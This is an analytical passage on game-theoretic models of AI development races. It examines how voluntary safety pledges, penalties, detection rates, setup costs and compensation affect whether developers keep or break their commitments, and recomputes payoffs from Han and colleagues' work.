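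The threat to race is at least believable when the rival is an open risk-taker, because once such a rival has declined to pledge, a pledger earns more by playing UNSAFE than by staying SAFE at any disaster risk up to 0.99. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that a similar threat can restrain two profit-maximising firms that make no pledges. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a lasting slowdown. When it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. In between, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other. A pledge could help there by leading both to expect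 restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because one firm can build a larger lead before the other responds. In the pledge model, firms can see who has refused to pledge before the race begins, so a firm that openly takes risks never gets this advantage.

A lab that holds back whatever its rivals do has much less influence on them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs that divide their computing power between research and other uses. When one lab adopts the research share that would be best for all three, the others slow down, but not all the way to that share. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. The other labs slow down at all because a disaster at one would destroy every lab's prospects, whereas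 in the pledge model an UNSAFE developer risks only its own gains.

People seem to respond to a rival's unsafe conduct by acting unsafely themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 participants act as companies in a short version of the race, and the rival's previous move was the most robust predictor of UNSAFE play. Among people who had just played SAFE in a level race, the odds of switching to UNSAFE were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played UNSAFE. This came from an exploratory analysis, so it doesn't establish that the rival's move caused the switch. The participants also couldn't make pledges, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to a rival that merely refused to pledge.

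A company whose rival refuses to pledge might drop only some of its precautions. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview that covers the pledge model, notes that this line of work considers only fully safe and fully unsafe conduct. Under the rules of the race, dropping only some precautions would achieve very little, because a pledger that played UNSAFE in every other round would average a speed of 1.25 and still lose the entire prize to an open risk-taker moving at 1.5. To make refusal unprofitable, a pledger has to be willing to drop all the precautions it offered to take.

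## Developers who break their pledge

Pledgers respond to developers who openly take risks by racing them, so the penalty matters only for developers who pledge and then break their pledge. Such a developer's payoff against a partner that punishes it depends on which of them wins the race once the penalty begins.

### The race after a broken pledge

The punishing pledger sees the violation in the first round and imposes the penalty from the second. By then it has W − 1 = 99 steps left, and the false pledger has W − s = 98.5. In the appendix to their 2021 paper on penalties, Han and colleagues give formulas for the rest of the race. The number of rounds each developer needs is

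pledger: 1 + (W − 1)/(1 − s_α)

false pledger: 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_β)

The one that needs fewer rounds takes the whole prize. (The preprint has an equals sign in the false pledger's winning condition where the journal version correctly has "less than".)

To get the payoff per round, add up a developer's income and divide it by the length of the race. With the efficient penalty (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1), the pledger finishes after 142.4 rounds and averages

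(0.6 + 10,000 + 141.4 × 1.33) / 142.4 = 71.5

After paying for precautions, the developer that keeps its pledge earns 0.6 from its share of the market in the first round and 1.33 in each later round. It also wins the prize at the end. The false pledger earns 2.4 in the first round and 1.67 in each later one, an average of 1.7 a round, and wins no prize. The table compares these payoffs with those under a penalty that harms both sides equally. The paper doesn't print these payoffs, but they follow from its formulas.

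| | s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1 | s_α = 1, s_β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds the pledger needs | 142 | Never finishes |
| Rounds the false pledger needs | 198 | 198 |
| Pledger's payoff | 71.5 | −1.0 |
| False pledger's payoff | 1.7 | 54.5(1 − p_r) |

In the right-hand column, the pledger makes no progress but keeps paying for precautions, while the false pledger has the whole market and eventually wins.

With the efficient penalty, the punishing pledger is risk-dominant over the false pledger at any disaster risk. With the equal penalty, it needs

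51 − 1 > (54.5 + 77)(1 − p_r)

which is true above a disaster risk of 0.62. (The figure of 0.60 given earlier for the same penalty left out the small per-round incomes.) The setup cost ε doesn't affect this comparison because both developers have signed and both pay it.

The threshold of 0.62 is less informative than it looks. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a single false pledger among punishing pledgers earns 21.8 a round to their 51, and a single punishing pledger among false pledgers loses 1 a round while they earn about 31. Either type is therefore at a large disadvantage when rare. In a population of 100 with β at 0.1 or more, both takeovers are improbable enough to ignore, and the risk-dominance test only identifies the less improbable one. If false pledgers become common under this penalty, they must have spread by some route other than invading a population of punishing pledgers.

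### Pledgers who leave the punishing to others

Developers who break their pledge can spread once pledgers who don't punish have replaced those who do, which can happen by chance while everyone keeps the pledge. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a false pledger then earns 61 a round while everyone else earns 51, and almost certainly takes over. False pledgers can no longer spread this way once the disaster risk reaches about 0.67, because cheating an honest partner no longer gives an advantage.

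Both kinds of developer have counterparts in earlier models of cooperation. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) included "fake committers", who accept a deal and then break it, and free-riders who keep a deal but leave the burden of arranging it to others. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) describes two well-known weaknesses of costly punishment: a rare punisher can hardly overturn a society of free-riders, and cooperators who don't punish often displace those who do. It shows that punishers can overcome both problems by excluding free-riders from the shared benefits.

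The equal penalty has the first weakness, since the lone punisher loses 1 a round. The efficient penalty doesn't, because it works much like exclusion, taking the prize from the false pledger and giving it to the punisher.

Han and colleagues describe non-punishing pledgers as free-riders on other developers' punishment, which is accurate when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. With the equal penalty, a pledger that meets a false pledger loses 1.0 if it punishes and earns 0.6 if it doesn't. With the efficient penalty, it earns 71.5 if it punishes and still only 0.6 if it doesn't, so a developer that doesn't punish is giving up a large gain. If one developer in every hundred kept cheating, punishers would average about 0.7 a round more than non-punishers, enough to stop the drift in a population of 100 with β = 1. The drift happens in the model because new strategies appear so rarely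 that pledgers can go for long periods without meeting a cheater.

Only some pledgers need to punish cheaters. At a disaster risk of 0.6, cheating stops being advantageous once about 17 per cent of pledgers are punishers under the efficient penalty, or about 25 per cent under the equal penalty.

False pledgers are harder to get rid of under the equal penalty, because a lone punisher can't take over. But when there is nobody honest left to exploit, they earn the same as open risk-takers, so open risk-takers can replace them by chance. Pledging can then spread among the open risk-takers as before.

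With 100 developers, a disaster risk of 0.6, β = 1 and a negligible ε, the population under the equal penalty consists of false pledgers about 65 per cent of the time and punishing pledgers about 33 per cent. Under the efficient penalty, it consists of punishing pledgers 98 per cent of the time. Pledges still improve on unconditional punishment, which leaves developers UNSAFE practically all the time under the equal penalty, but the equal penalty removes most of the benefit of pledging.

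A setup cost, ε, changes this considerably. False pledgers pay it to one another for agreements none of them keeps, while open risk-takers pay nothing. If ε is 1 a round and developers pay it only when a pledge takes effect, false pledgers soon give up pledging, honest pledgers replace the open risk-takers, and unsafe conduct falls to about 6 per cent. Han and colleagues report that some false pledgers remain under the equal penalty, but they give no value for ε, so one can't tell from the payoffs how many to expect.

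### An outside body that slows violators

Han and colleagues also let an institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, impose the penalty. The institution lowers a violator's speed by s_β, but only where both developers have pledged. Honest pledgers lose no speed, and because no developer has to punish, free-riders have no punishers to replace. Four strategies remain: non-punishing pledgers, false pledgers, unpledged safe developers and open risk-takers.

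With s_β = 1, an honest pledger finishes after 100 rounds and averages about 102, while the false pledger gets 1.3. When two false pledgers meet under peer punishment, neither penalises the other, so both race at full speed and earn 77(1 − p_r). The institution slows both, which cuts their payoff to about 27(1 − p_r). False pledgers therefore do badly against everyone except developers who haven't pledged.

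The published comparison covers penalties of 1 and 0.5, with and without pledges, over a range of speeds and disaster risks. Pledges remove the over-regulation that results when an institution punishes every unsafe developer, and they make unsafe conduct much rarer in the dilemma zone. Results in that zone are weaker with the penalty of 0.5.

The speeds explain the weaker results. A penalty of 0.5 slows a false pledger from 1.5 to 1, the same speed as its honest partner. The false pledger keeps the half step it gained in the first round, so it finishes half a round early and wins the entire prize. Cheating is therefore advantageous up to a disaster risk of about 0.50. Above that risk, pledges can hold, whereas without pledges the same penalty makes safe conduct risk-dominant only from about 0.66. A penalty of 0.51 would let the honest pledger win, so the result at 0.5 depends heavily on the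 winner-takes-all prize.

To deter developers from breaking their pledge, an institution has to slow violators down by more than they gain from cutting corners. It may not know how much speed they gain, but in the model it can safely set the penalty too high, because only developers who break their pledge are ever punished. Real institutions would sometimes accuse the wrong developer, so very heavy penalties might discourage honest companies from signing.

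The institution also needs a reason to look for violations. *Both eyes open* (2023) models two ways of paying regulators who oversee AI companies. A bounty rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches, which encourages good detection but pays nothing when every company is safe. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays all regulators from the start and takes the money back from those who miss unsafe conduct. Vigilant incentives seem better suited to pledges, because if pledges work, there are few violators to catch, and a regulator paid only through bounties would have little reason to keep its tools up to date.

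### When cheating can go unnoticed

The models described so far assume that the pledger or the institution always notices a violation after one round. In the original race model, the chance of discovery hardly deters anyone, because it lowers a developer's payoff by at most 2.4, while an unsafe winner gets 150 a round from the prize. Discovering a broken pledge has to trigger the speed penalty to deter developers.

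Suppose a punishing pledger catches a false pledger after the first round with probability d and otherwise never finds out. With the efficient penalty and a disaster risk of 0.6, cheating a population of punishing pledgers stops paying when

61(1 − d) + 1.7d < 51

which requires d to be above 17 per cent. This matches the share of punishers needed earlier, since a cheat gets away equally well with a partner who doesn't notice and one who doesn't punish. If only half the pledgers punish, they have to catch 34 per cent.

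It takes more detection for pledgers to be risk-dominant. An unsuspecting pledger earns only 0.6 from a false pledger, so the condition is

51 + 71.5d + 0.6(1 − d) > 61(1 − d) + 1.7d + 30.8

and d has to be above 31 per cent. The table repeats both calculations for other disaster risks.

| Disaster risk | Cheating stops paying above | Pledgers risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 54% |
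| 0.5 | 34% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 31% |
| 0.7 | No detection needed | 15% |

Pledges need the most policing near the bottom of the dilemma zone, where a developer who cheats successfully is more likely to keep what it wins. The figures assume that pledgers never accuse an honest partner, that detection costs nothing and that developers respond to average payoffs. It would take a higher detection rate to deter a company that thinks it is better than others at hiding its work.

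They also assume that pledgers catch violators early. An undetected false pledger gains half a step every round and finishes after about 67 rounds. Its partner can still overtake it and win if the penalty starts after 36 rounds, but not if it starts after 37. An investigation that takes more than about half the expected length of the race therefore comes too late for the honest developer to win, although it still delays the winner. Within that window, the detection rate can be low. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a chance of detection of about half a per cent in each round is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

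Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a similar result for two countries that agree to pause AI development. In his example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and resumes the race. The same arithmetic as above gives a detection threshold of 32 per cent. Gan points out that at this threshold a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The threshold deters only a country that weighs the odds as the model assumes, and it gives little protection against one that doesn't. A pledge policed at the 17 per cent level would likewise miss five out of six violators.

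In Gan's model, the time available to detect cheating also shrinks, from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 after two years. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country starts to cheat, the faster it catches up. Monitoring then has to find violations about twice as quickly to have the same effect. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement, and in the main example the required monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. The pledge model has no such limit because it treats detection as free.

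### Pledges without a penalty

Without a penalty for breaking it, a pledge is easy to sign and means very little. At a disaster risk of 0.6, with β = 1 and a negligible ε, the population consists of false pledgers more than 95 per cent of the time, and developers who keep their pledges prevail about 1 per cent of the time.

Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same gap between signing and complying in a game that players could leave. The option to leave made players slightly more willing to promise cooperation, but as soon as promising cost anything, cooperation fell almost to zero and most players left. When an institution rewarded those who kept their promise, false promisers became rare and cooperation spread, but the reward had to be about three quarters of what a player earns from mutual cooperation. A more flexible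 rule also rewarded players who signed and then left without cheating, and some signed just to collect the reward. A safety pledge that lets companies withdraw halfway through the race could have a similar loophole. The AI race model excludes this possibility because its pledges last until the end.

Han and colleagues accept that a voluntary approach needs enforcement, by peers or an institution, to be effective. Under their own payoffs, however, a promise can be enough if the partner believes it and the disaster risk is above about 0.67.

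The proposal relies on penalties, so it is closer to an enforceable contract than to soft law. Han and colleagues note that insurers, journals and research funders can enforce soft law indirectly, as can governments when they act against deceptive business practices. But they doubt that such incentives are enough for a technology with global effects, and expect that an international institution would have to support the penalties. They call the result a voluntary "hard law" mechanism.

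Another proposed penalty is to damage a violator's public reputation, which could be efficient because publishing evidence takes the accuser little effort. The violator would have to lose enough staff, customers or partners to slow its development before the race ends. Enforcing a contract would also have to slow the violator during the race, since damages awarded by a court years later wouldn't change who finishes first. With pledges, a regulator doesn't have to estimate the disaster risk, but somebody must still be able to inspect a leading developer's work and slow it down during the race.

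## Compensation and the cost of setting up an agreement

In the race model, the penalty for breaking a pledge is a slowdown. In an earlier model by the same researchers, from *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, the violator compensates the partner instead. Setting up the agreement also has a cost, which affects the outcome more than the size of the compensation does. Han and colleagues kept this cost in the AI race model but never varied it.

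### Proposers and the players who exploit them

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs a player k and gives the other player v, which is larger than k. (The paper calls these c and b, letters that already have other meanings in the race model.) Two cooperators earn v − k each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player cooperates, that player loses k and the other gains v.

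Either player can propose a deal to cooperate before they play. The proposer pays a setup cost, ε, to arrange it. A partner who accepts the deal and then defects owes the proposer compensation, δ. If the partner refuses, the two don't play, and both earn nothing.

The model has five kinds of player:

- A proposer offers a deal, pays for it and cooperates if the partner accepts. When two proposers meet, only one has to pay, so each loses ε/2 on average.
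- A cooperator always cooperates. It accepts deals but never offers one.
- A defector always defects and refuses every deal.
- A fake committer accepts a deal and then defects.
- A commitment free-rider accepts a deal and keeps it, but never pays for one. If nobody offers a deal, it defects.

The table shows what the player on the left earns when v = 2, k = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4, the values used in the paper's example.

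| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free-rider | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, the population consists of proposers most of the time. Cooperators sometimes replace them because they benefit from every agreement without paying the setup cost. Some type of defector then exploits the cooperators until proposers take over again.

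### How much a deal can cost

Free-riders set the limit on the setup cost. A proposer is risk-dominant over a free-rider when

(v − k − ε/2) + (v − k − ε) > (v − k) + 0

On the left are the proposer's payoffs against its own kind and against a free-rider. The free-rider does better when the two meet, since it gets v − k without paying, but earns nothing from other free-riders because none of them ever offers a deal. The condition simplifies to

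ε < 2(v − k)/3

or 0.67 in the example. Above this limit, free-riders displace proposers. With nobody left to offer deals, they all defect. Ordinary defectors are less of a threat, because a proposer simply refuses to play with them. They would gain the upper hand only if ε exceeded 2(v − k), which is 2 in the example.

The compensation has to deter fake committers. A proposer is risk-dominant over one when

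(v − k − ε/2) + (δ − k − ε) > (v − δ) + 0

which simplifies to

δ > k + 3ε/4

A player who breaks a deal saves k, the cost of cooperating, so the compensation must be at least k. The extra 3ε/4 offsets the setup cost, which proposers bear and fakes don't. At ε = 0.25, the threshold is 1.19.

### Why higher compensation adds little

In the table, the compensation δ affects only the two payoffs from a meeting between a proposer and a fake committer. Once fakes can't spread, hardly anyone pays it. With δ = 2 and the paper's other values (100 players and β = 0.1), a single fake among proposers has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of taking over. Raising δ to 4 lowers that chance further, but it is already close to zero. A higher δ also has no effect on free-riders, who keep every deal they accept. The setup cost, however, lowers a proposer's payoff in every deal, including those with honest partners.

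Higher compensation does help if proposers can't always collect it. If a violator pays only with probability p, the average compensation is pδ, which must exceed the same threshold. A deal with δ = 4 therefore still works if proposers collect in about 30 per cent of cases.

Setting compensation too high also gives proposers a reason to allege breaches that never happened, a problem the model leaves out. Whenever δ is greater than v, a proposer earns more from a partner who breaks the agreement than from one who keeps it. At δ = 4, a proposer earns 2.75 from a fake committer but only 0.75 from a free-rider who keeps the deal. In the example, any compensation between 1.19 and 2 deters fake committers without giving proposers this incentive.

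Players who punish defectors without a prior deal need a much harsher penalty than players who make a deal first. When punishing costs 0.05, they have to inflict a loss of about 14 to achieve as much cooperation as deals that cost 0.05 to set up. But when these costs are high, punishing without a deal works better than making deals because it also penalizes free-riders.

Compensation can also make an agreement fairer. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) applied ε and δ to firms that agree to adopt different technologies, one of which is more profitable. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) studied a version in which a third party arranges the agreement and the firm with the more profitable technology pays the other. An AI developer with a large lead might similarly give up more than its rival by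 pledging. The race model leaves out this difference because both developers start level.

### Sharing the cost

Proposers can deal with free-riders by insisting that partners pay half the setup cost. A free-rider must then either contribute or go without the deal. The limit on the setup cost rises to the one that applies against ordinary defectors, and deterring fakes takes less compensation:

ε < 2(v − k) and δ > k + ε/4

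The table shows the compensation needed when v = 2 and k = 1.

| Setup cost | Proposer pays alone | Partners share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| 1 | Free-riders take over | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | Free-riders take over | 1.38 |

An agreement can spread as long as each partner's half of the setup cost is smaller than v − k, the gain from cooperating. When the setup cost is close to zero, proposers do slightly better by covering it all themselves, because asking for a contribution deters some partners.

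*Words are not Wind* (2023) models players who also have reputations. Cooperation evolved wherever its benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and setting up the agreement, but it declined somewhat when the setup cost was very low relative to the benefit, apparently because fakes were then less deterred from entering agreements. A setup cost also deterred false pledgers in the AI race under the equal penalty.

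### Long agreements and honest mistakes

A setup cost matters less if the agreement lasts. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015), the same two players meet for ten rounds on average and pay the setup cost, ε, only once. Players sometimes defect by mistake, which ends the agreement and triggers the compensation.

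The most successful players proposed a deal, kept to it, and defected for the rest of the game once it broke down. This response worked better than copying the partner's last move or refusing to keep playing. In the AI race, such retaliation would come too late to prevent the loss of the prize.

Revenge for an accidental breach is wasteful, so the researchers also let players apologise by paying their partner γ to keep the deal going. Apologies increased cooperation only if γ was greater than k, the cost of cooperating. Otherwise, cheats defected in every round and apologised each time. To deter players who accept deals but never propose them, γ has to exceed k + 3ε/4, the same threshold as for δ, because a habitual cheat's apology is equivalent to compensation. When a tenth of all moves were mistakes, apologising stopped being worthwhile once γ reached about 7, and players did better by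 ending the deal.

Developers in the race model never break a pledge by accident, but a real company might, for instance by releasing a product before finishing a promised test. By the same reasoning, the company would have to give back at least the half step it gained by skipping precautions for one round.

### Free-riders who keep defectors out

In the models described so far, one strategy always eventually takes over the whole population. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues dropped this assumption in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (2017). They found that in one-shot games, proposers and commitment free-riders can coexist indefinitely. When free-riders are rare, they do better than proposers because somebody nearly always offers them a deal. As they spread, they meet each other more often, and they earn nothing when they do.

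Whether this helps or hurts depends on when the proposer pays. If it pays only after the partner has accepted, the mixture contains a share of proposers equal to

1 − (ε/2)/(v − k − ε/2)

or 86 per cent with the values used above. The remaining 14 per cent are free-riders, who slightly reduce cooperation because they defect against each other. Proposers would manage better without them.

If the proposer pays before it knows the answer, the share of proposers is 1 − ε/(v − k), or 75 per cent. But in this case, removing the free-riders lets defectors take over. A lone proposer among defectors pays 0.25 for every refused offer and gets nothing back, so proposers can't spread. Free-riders can spread by chance, because they earn the same as defectors when nobody proposes. Once their share exceeds a quarter, a proposer finds enough willing partners to cover the cost of the refusals.

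Free-riders help only in one-shot games. In repeated games, proposers usually do better without them, and when apologies cost too little, free-riding cheats take over. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also tested a deposit that players forfeit to an institution if they defect. The results were similar to those with compensation, so it seems to matter little whether the partner receives the money, as long as the violator loses it.

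### The setup cost in the AI race

In the 2013 model, a proposer whose offer is refused walks away with nothing lost and nothing gained. AI developers can't call off the race, and if one declines to pledge, both play UNSAFE. What a pledge can cost therefore depends on how much better a safe race is than an unsafe one:

ε < 51 − 77(1 − p_r)

This condition has the same form as the rule for shared costs, where each partner's half must be smaller than the gain from cooperating. Both developers bear the setup cost when they pledge, so the race has no commitment free-riders. Pledgers who don't punish avoid the cost of punishing but still bear the setup cost. Each developer's setup cost can be at most 4.8 a round at a disaster risk of 0.4, and at most 20.2 at a risk of 0.6.

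The same condition gives the disaster risk above which pledging is risk-dominant over open risk-taking:

p_r > 1 − (51 − ε)/77

If a developer owes the cost even when its rival refuses, ε counts twice:

p_r > 1 − (51 − 2ε)/77

The table shows both thresholds. The second column gives the total cost over a 100-round safe race as a share of the 5,000 that each developer wins.

| ε per round | Share of winnings | Threshold if owed only when both pledge | Threshold if owed even after a refusal |
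|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.86 |

A setup cost of a few per cent of the winnings hardly affects the result. If the cost is 20 a round, pledges fail to help in more than half of the dilemma zone, even if developers pay only when both pledge. If they also pay after a refusal, the level of risk above which pledges help lies beyond the dilemma zone, where safe conduct would spread without a pledge.

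When developers pay only if both pledge, the cost prevents only agreements that wouldn't benefit them. At ε = 5 and a disaster risk of 0.38, two pledgers would earn 46 each after paying, while two open risk-takers earn 47.7. People outside the race might still want that agreement, which would be a reason to lower the cost. When developers also pay after a refusal, the cost prevents some agreements that would have benefited both sides. At ε = 5, this happens at disaster risks between 0.40 and 0.47.

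Paying after a refusal also makes it much harder for pledges to get started in an unsafe industry. A lone pledger that owes 5 a round whatever its rivals do earns less than the open risk-takers around it. At a disaster risk of 0.6, pledging pays only if the share of developers who pledge is above

5 / (51 − 30.8)

or about 25 per cent. With 100 developers and β = 1, chance would practically never produce that many, so a large group would have to sign at about the same time. If ε is 1, the share needed is only 5 per cent.

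A conditional offer would avoid most of this problem. Companies could first find out whether their rivals are willing to sign, then start spending on lawyers and auditors only once enough have agreed. Some costs would still come first, such as negotiating the terms and checking that competition law allows the agreement.

It isn't clear which version Han and colleagues used, because they don't say whether a developer still pays the setup cost, ε, if its rival refuses. They varied the penalties and the intensity of selection but not ε, which had decided the outcome in the 2013 model. Their figure captions list the other parameters but omit ε. In their results, punishing pledgers prevail from the lower part of the dilemma zone, which suggests that ε was small.

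Two other models suggest such a test would matter. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, where the alternative to an agreement is also a race, halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which the pause can hold from about 19 months to 32. Doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. In Song and Han's model, rewards for keeping a promise can sustain cooperation even when promising is expensive, but if the cost is high enough, the population has a net loss.

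### Compensation in the race

Han and colleagues didn't include compensation in their race model, but their payoffs show how large a payment would have to be to replace the speed penalty. Suppose a false pledger races at full speed, wins and then owes its partner part of the prize, which it can pay only if disaster hasn't wiped out its gains. At a disaster risk of 0.6, pledgers are then risk-dominant if the payment is more than about a third of the prize. Near the bottom of the dilemma zone, the payment has to be about half the prize.

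Compensation this large could deter cheating even if a court awarded it after the race, because it would take away enough of the prize that cheating would not be worth the risk. The court would have to collect thousands of times what a developer earns in one round, possibly from a company that had just come to dominate its field. Han and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI developers promise in advance to share very large profits with society. They note that it would require significant legal infrastructure and suggest that safety pledges could rely on ordinary contracts instead. But a contract that entitled the honest developer to a third of the prize would need much of the same infrastructure.

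## Who joins, and agreements among more than two developers

Penalties and compensation affect only developers who have signed. Even a developer who would gain from an agreement may stay out if joining costs too much. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han (2022) treated joining and compliance as separate problems and asked how an institution should divide a fixed budget between them.

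### Paying players to join or to comply

Han used the one-off prisoner's dilemma from the earlier commitment models, in which a cooperator loses k and the other player gains v. Each player decides whether to join an agreement to cooperate, what to do if it takes effect, and what to do if it doesn't. These three choices give eight strategies, including counterparts of the false pledger and the open risk-taker. The most important is the conditional cooperator, who joins, cooperates if the agreement takes effect, and defects if it doesn't. An agreement takes effect only if both players join, and each then bears half the setup cost, ε.

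The institution has a budget of u per player. It gives a share j of this to everyone willing to join, even if the partner refuses, much as some countries ran lotteries for people who got vaccinated against Covid-19. It uses the rest either to reward players who keep the agreement or to fine those who break it. Conditional cooperators are risk-dominant over players who join and then defect when

(1 − j)u > k

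The money left for compliance therefore has to exceed what a cheat saves, whether the institution uses rewards or fines. For conditional cooperators to be risk-dominant over players who refuse to join and defect, the setup cost has to stay below a limit:

with rewards: ε < 2(v − k) + 2(1 + j)u

with fines: ε < 2(v − k) + 4ju

Han gives these limits for j = 0, and the general versions follow from his payoffs. The table shows them for v = 2, k = 1 and u = 2.

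| Share spent on joining | Left for compliance | Highest setup cost, with rewards | Highest setup cost, with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

Rewards for compliance attract players who would rather stay out, because a player has to join to earn them. Fines don't attract these players, so spending part of the budget to encourage joining helps much more when the institution relies on fines. In this example, that share has to stay just below half, because at half the remaining money is too little to deter cheating.

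Han's simulations of 100 players are consistent with this. Rewards usually produced more cooperation than fines, but not when both the budget and the setup cost were small. The higher the setup cost, the larger the share of the budget that should go to encouraging players to join. With a budget of 1, which only just covers the cost of cooperating, spending everything on compliance was better unless joining was expensive. If the institution spent too much on encouraging players to join, those who signed and then defected soon took over.

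The comparison makes rewards look better than they are, though, because the two schemes have the same budget but spend different amounts. Once everyone complies, the institution spends nothing on fines, but it would still have to pay rewards of u per player in every game. In Han's example, cooperation gains each player 1, and the institution has to pay each of them more than 1 to secure it. Rewards make more sense where the benefit of cooperation is much larger than its cost. Han also notes that rewards may be more expensive when compliance is common.

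In the AI race, rewards create another problem. Suppose a government pays developers ρ a round when they pledge and keep the pledge. Pledging is then risk-dominant over open risk-taking when

p_r > 1 − (51 − ε + ρ)/77

If ρ equals ε, the payment refunds the setup cost and the threshold returns to 0.34, the bottom of the dilemma zone. If ρ exceeds ε by 10, the threshold falls to 0.21, and developers pledge in races where they would earn more as a group without precautions. This is over-regulation again, caused by a subsidy instead of a penalty. A government that also cares about people outside the race might accept that, but it would then need its own estimate of the risk, and pledges are meant to make such an estimate unnecessary.

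### Why mistakes in joining can help

Han also looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning those that can keep out every rare newcomer. He checked almost 860,000 combinations of budget, setup cost, spending on joining and error rate. The conditional cooperator was the only cooperative strategy that could be stable, and only if the budget at least covered the cost of cooperating.

Players also had to be able to make mistakes about joining. Without mistakes, conditional cooperators can't keep out players who join, keep the agreement and would cooperate even without one. The two types behave identically as long as everyone joins, so unconditional cooperators can replace conditional ones by chance. Players who refuse to join can then exploit the unconditional cooperators. If somebody occasionally fails to join by accident, the agreement lapses, and a conditional cooperator earns 2 from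 an unconditional one, who loses 1, which is enough to stop unconditional cooperators from taking over by chance.

The gain in overall cooperation was slight, and mistakes would be harmful in the AI race. If each of two developers failed to sign 5 per cent of the time, about one race in ten would have no pledge, and both developers would play UNSAFE in that race. There is no reason to make signing unreliable on purpose, because a few genuine refusals in the industry would also reveal the difference between conditional and unconditional safety.

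### When several developers race at once

In the pledge model each race has two developers. Han and colleagues extended the race itself, without pledges, to N developers who all compete for the same prize. A SAFE developer wins a share only if every other developer is SAFE too, because a single UNSAFE rival beats them all. SAFE is therefore risk-dominant only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. With two developers, N × H_N is 3, which gives the earlier boundary of 0.78. With five, it is about 11.4, and the boundary rises to 0.94. (The lower figures given earlier for three and five developers describe small industries whose members race in pairs.) The innovation zone still ends at 0.33, because adding developers divides the prize further whether they are safe or not. The dilemma zone thus takes over most of the compliance zone. Han and colleagues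 write that the compliance zone disappears, but by their formula it only shrinks towards nothing.

One can add a pledge to this larger race that takes effect only if all N developers sign. If anyone refuses, everyone plays UNSAFE, and a pledger earns the same as an open risk-taker. These equal payoffs cancel, as they did with two developers, so with no setup cost the pledge is risk-dominant above 0.33 for any N. But each developer's share of the prize shrinks as N grows, so a given setup cost matters more. The table leaves out the small per-round incomes and assumes that developers pay ε only if the pledge takes effect.

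| Developers in the race | SAFE without a pledge | Pledge, ε = 1 | Pledge, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

By this measure, pledges become more useful but much harder to start as races get more crowded. In a two-developer race, pledgers benefit when two of them meet, but in a six-developer race nobody benefits until six pledgers meet. With 100 developers, a disaster risk of 0.6, β = 1 and no setup cost, the probability that pledging spreads from one developer to all the others is about 0.02 in six-developer races, compared with 0.26 in two-developer races and 0.01 by chance alone.

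Compliance also gets harder with more developers. With two developers and no penalty, breaking a pledge is worthwhile only while the risk of disaster is below 0.67. With six, a developer that cheats and escapes disaster wins the whole prize instead of a sixth of it, so cheating is worthwhile up to a risk of 0.89.

The efficient penalty is attractive in a two-developer race mainly because the punisher overtakes the violator and wins. That advantage also disappears if a third developer keeps the pledge but leaves the punishing to others. The third developer continues at full speed and finishes after 100 rounds, long before the punisher. Each honest developer would therefore rather another did the punishing. They could share the burden equally or leave the penalty to an outside institution.

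### Everyone or almost everyone

Unanimous agreement is hard to reach even when every developer is keen. If six firms each join independently with probability 0.9, all six join only 53 per cent of the time. At least five join 89 per cent of the time, and at least four 98 per cent. For all six to join nine times out of ten, each firm would have to join with a probability of more than 98 per cent. Real firms watch each other, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. Each signature could encourage other firms to sign, but one public refusal could also put them off. A unanimity rule also gives every firm a veto, which it could use to demand better terms.

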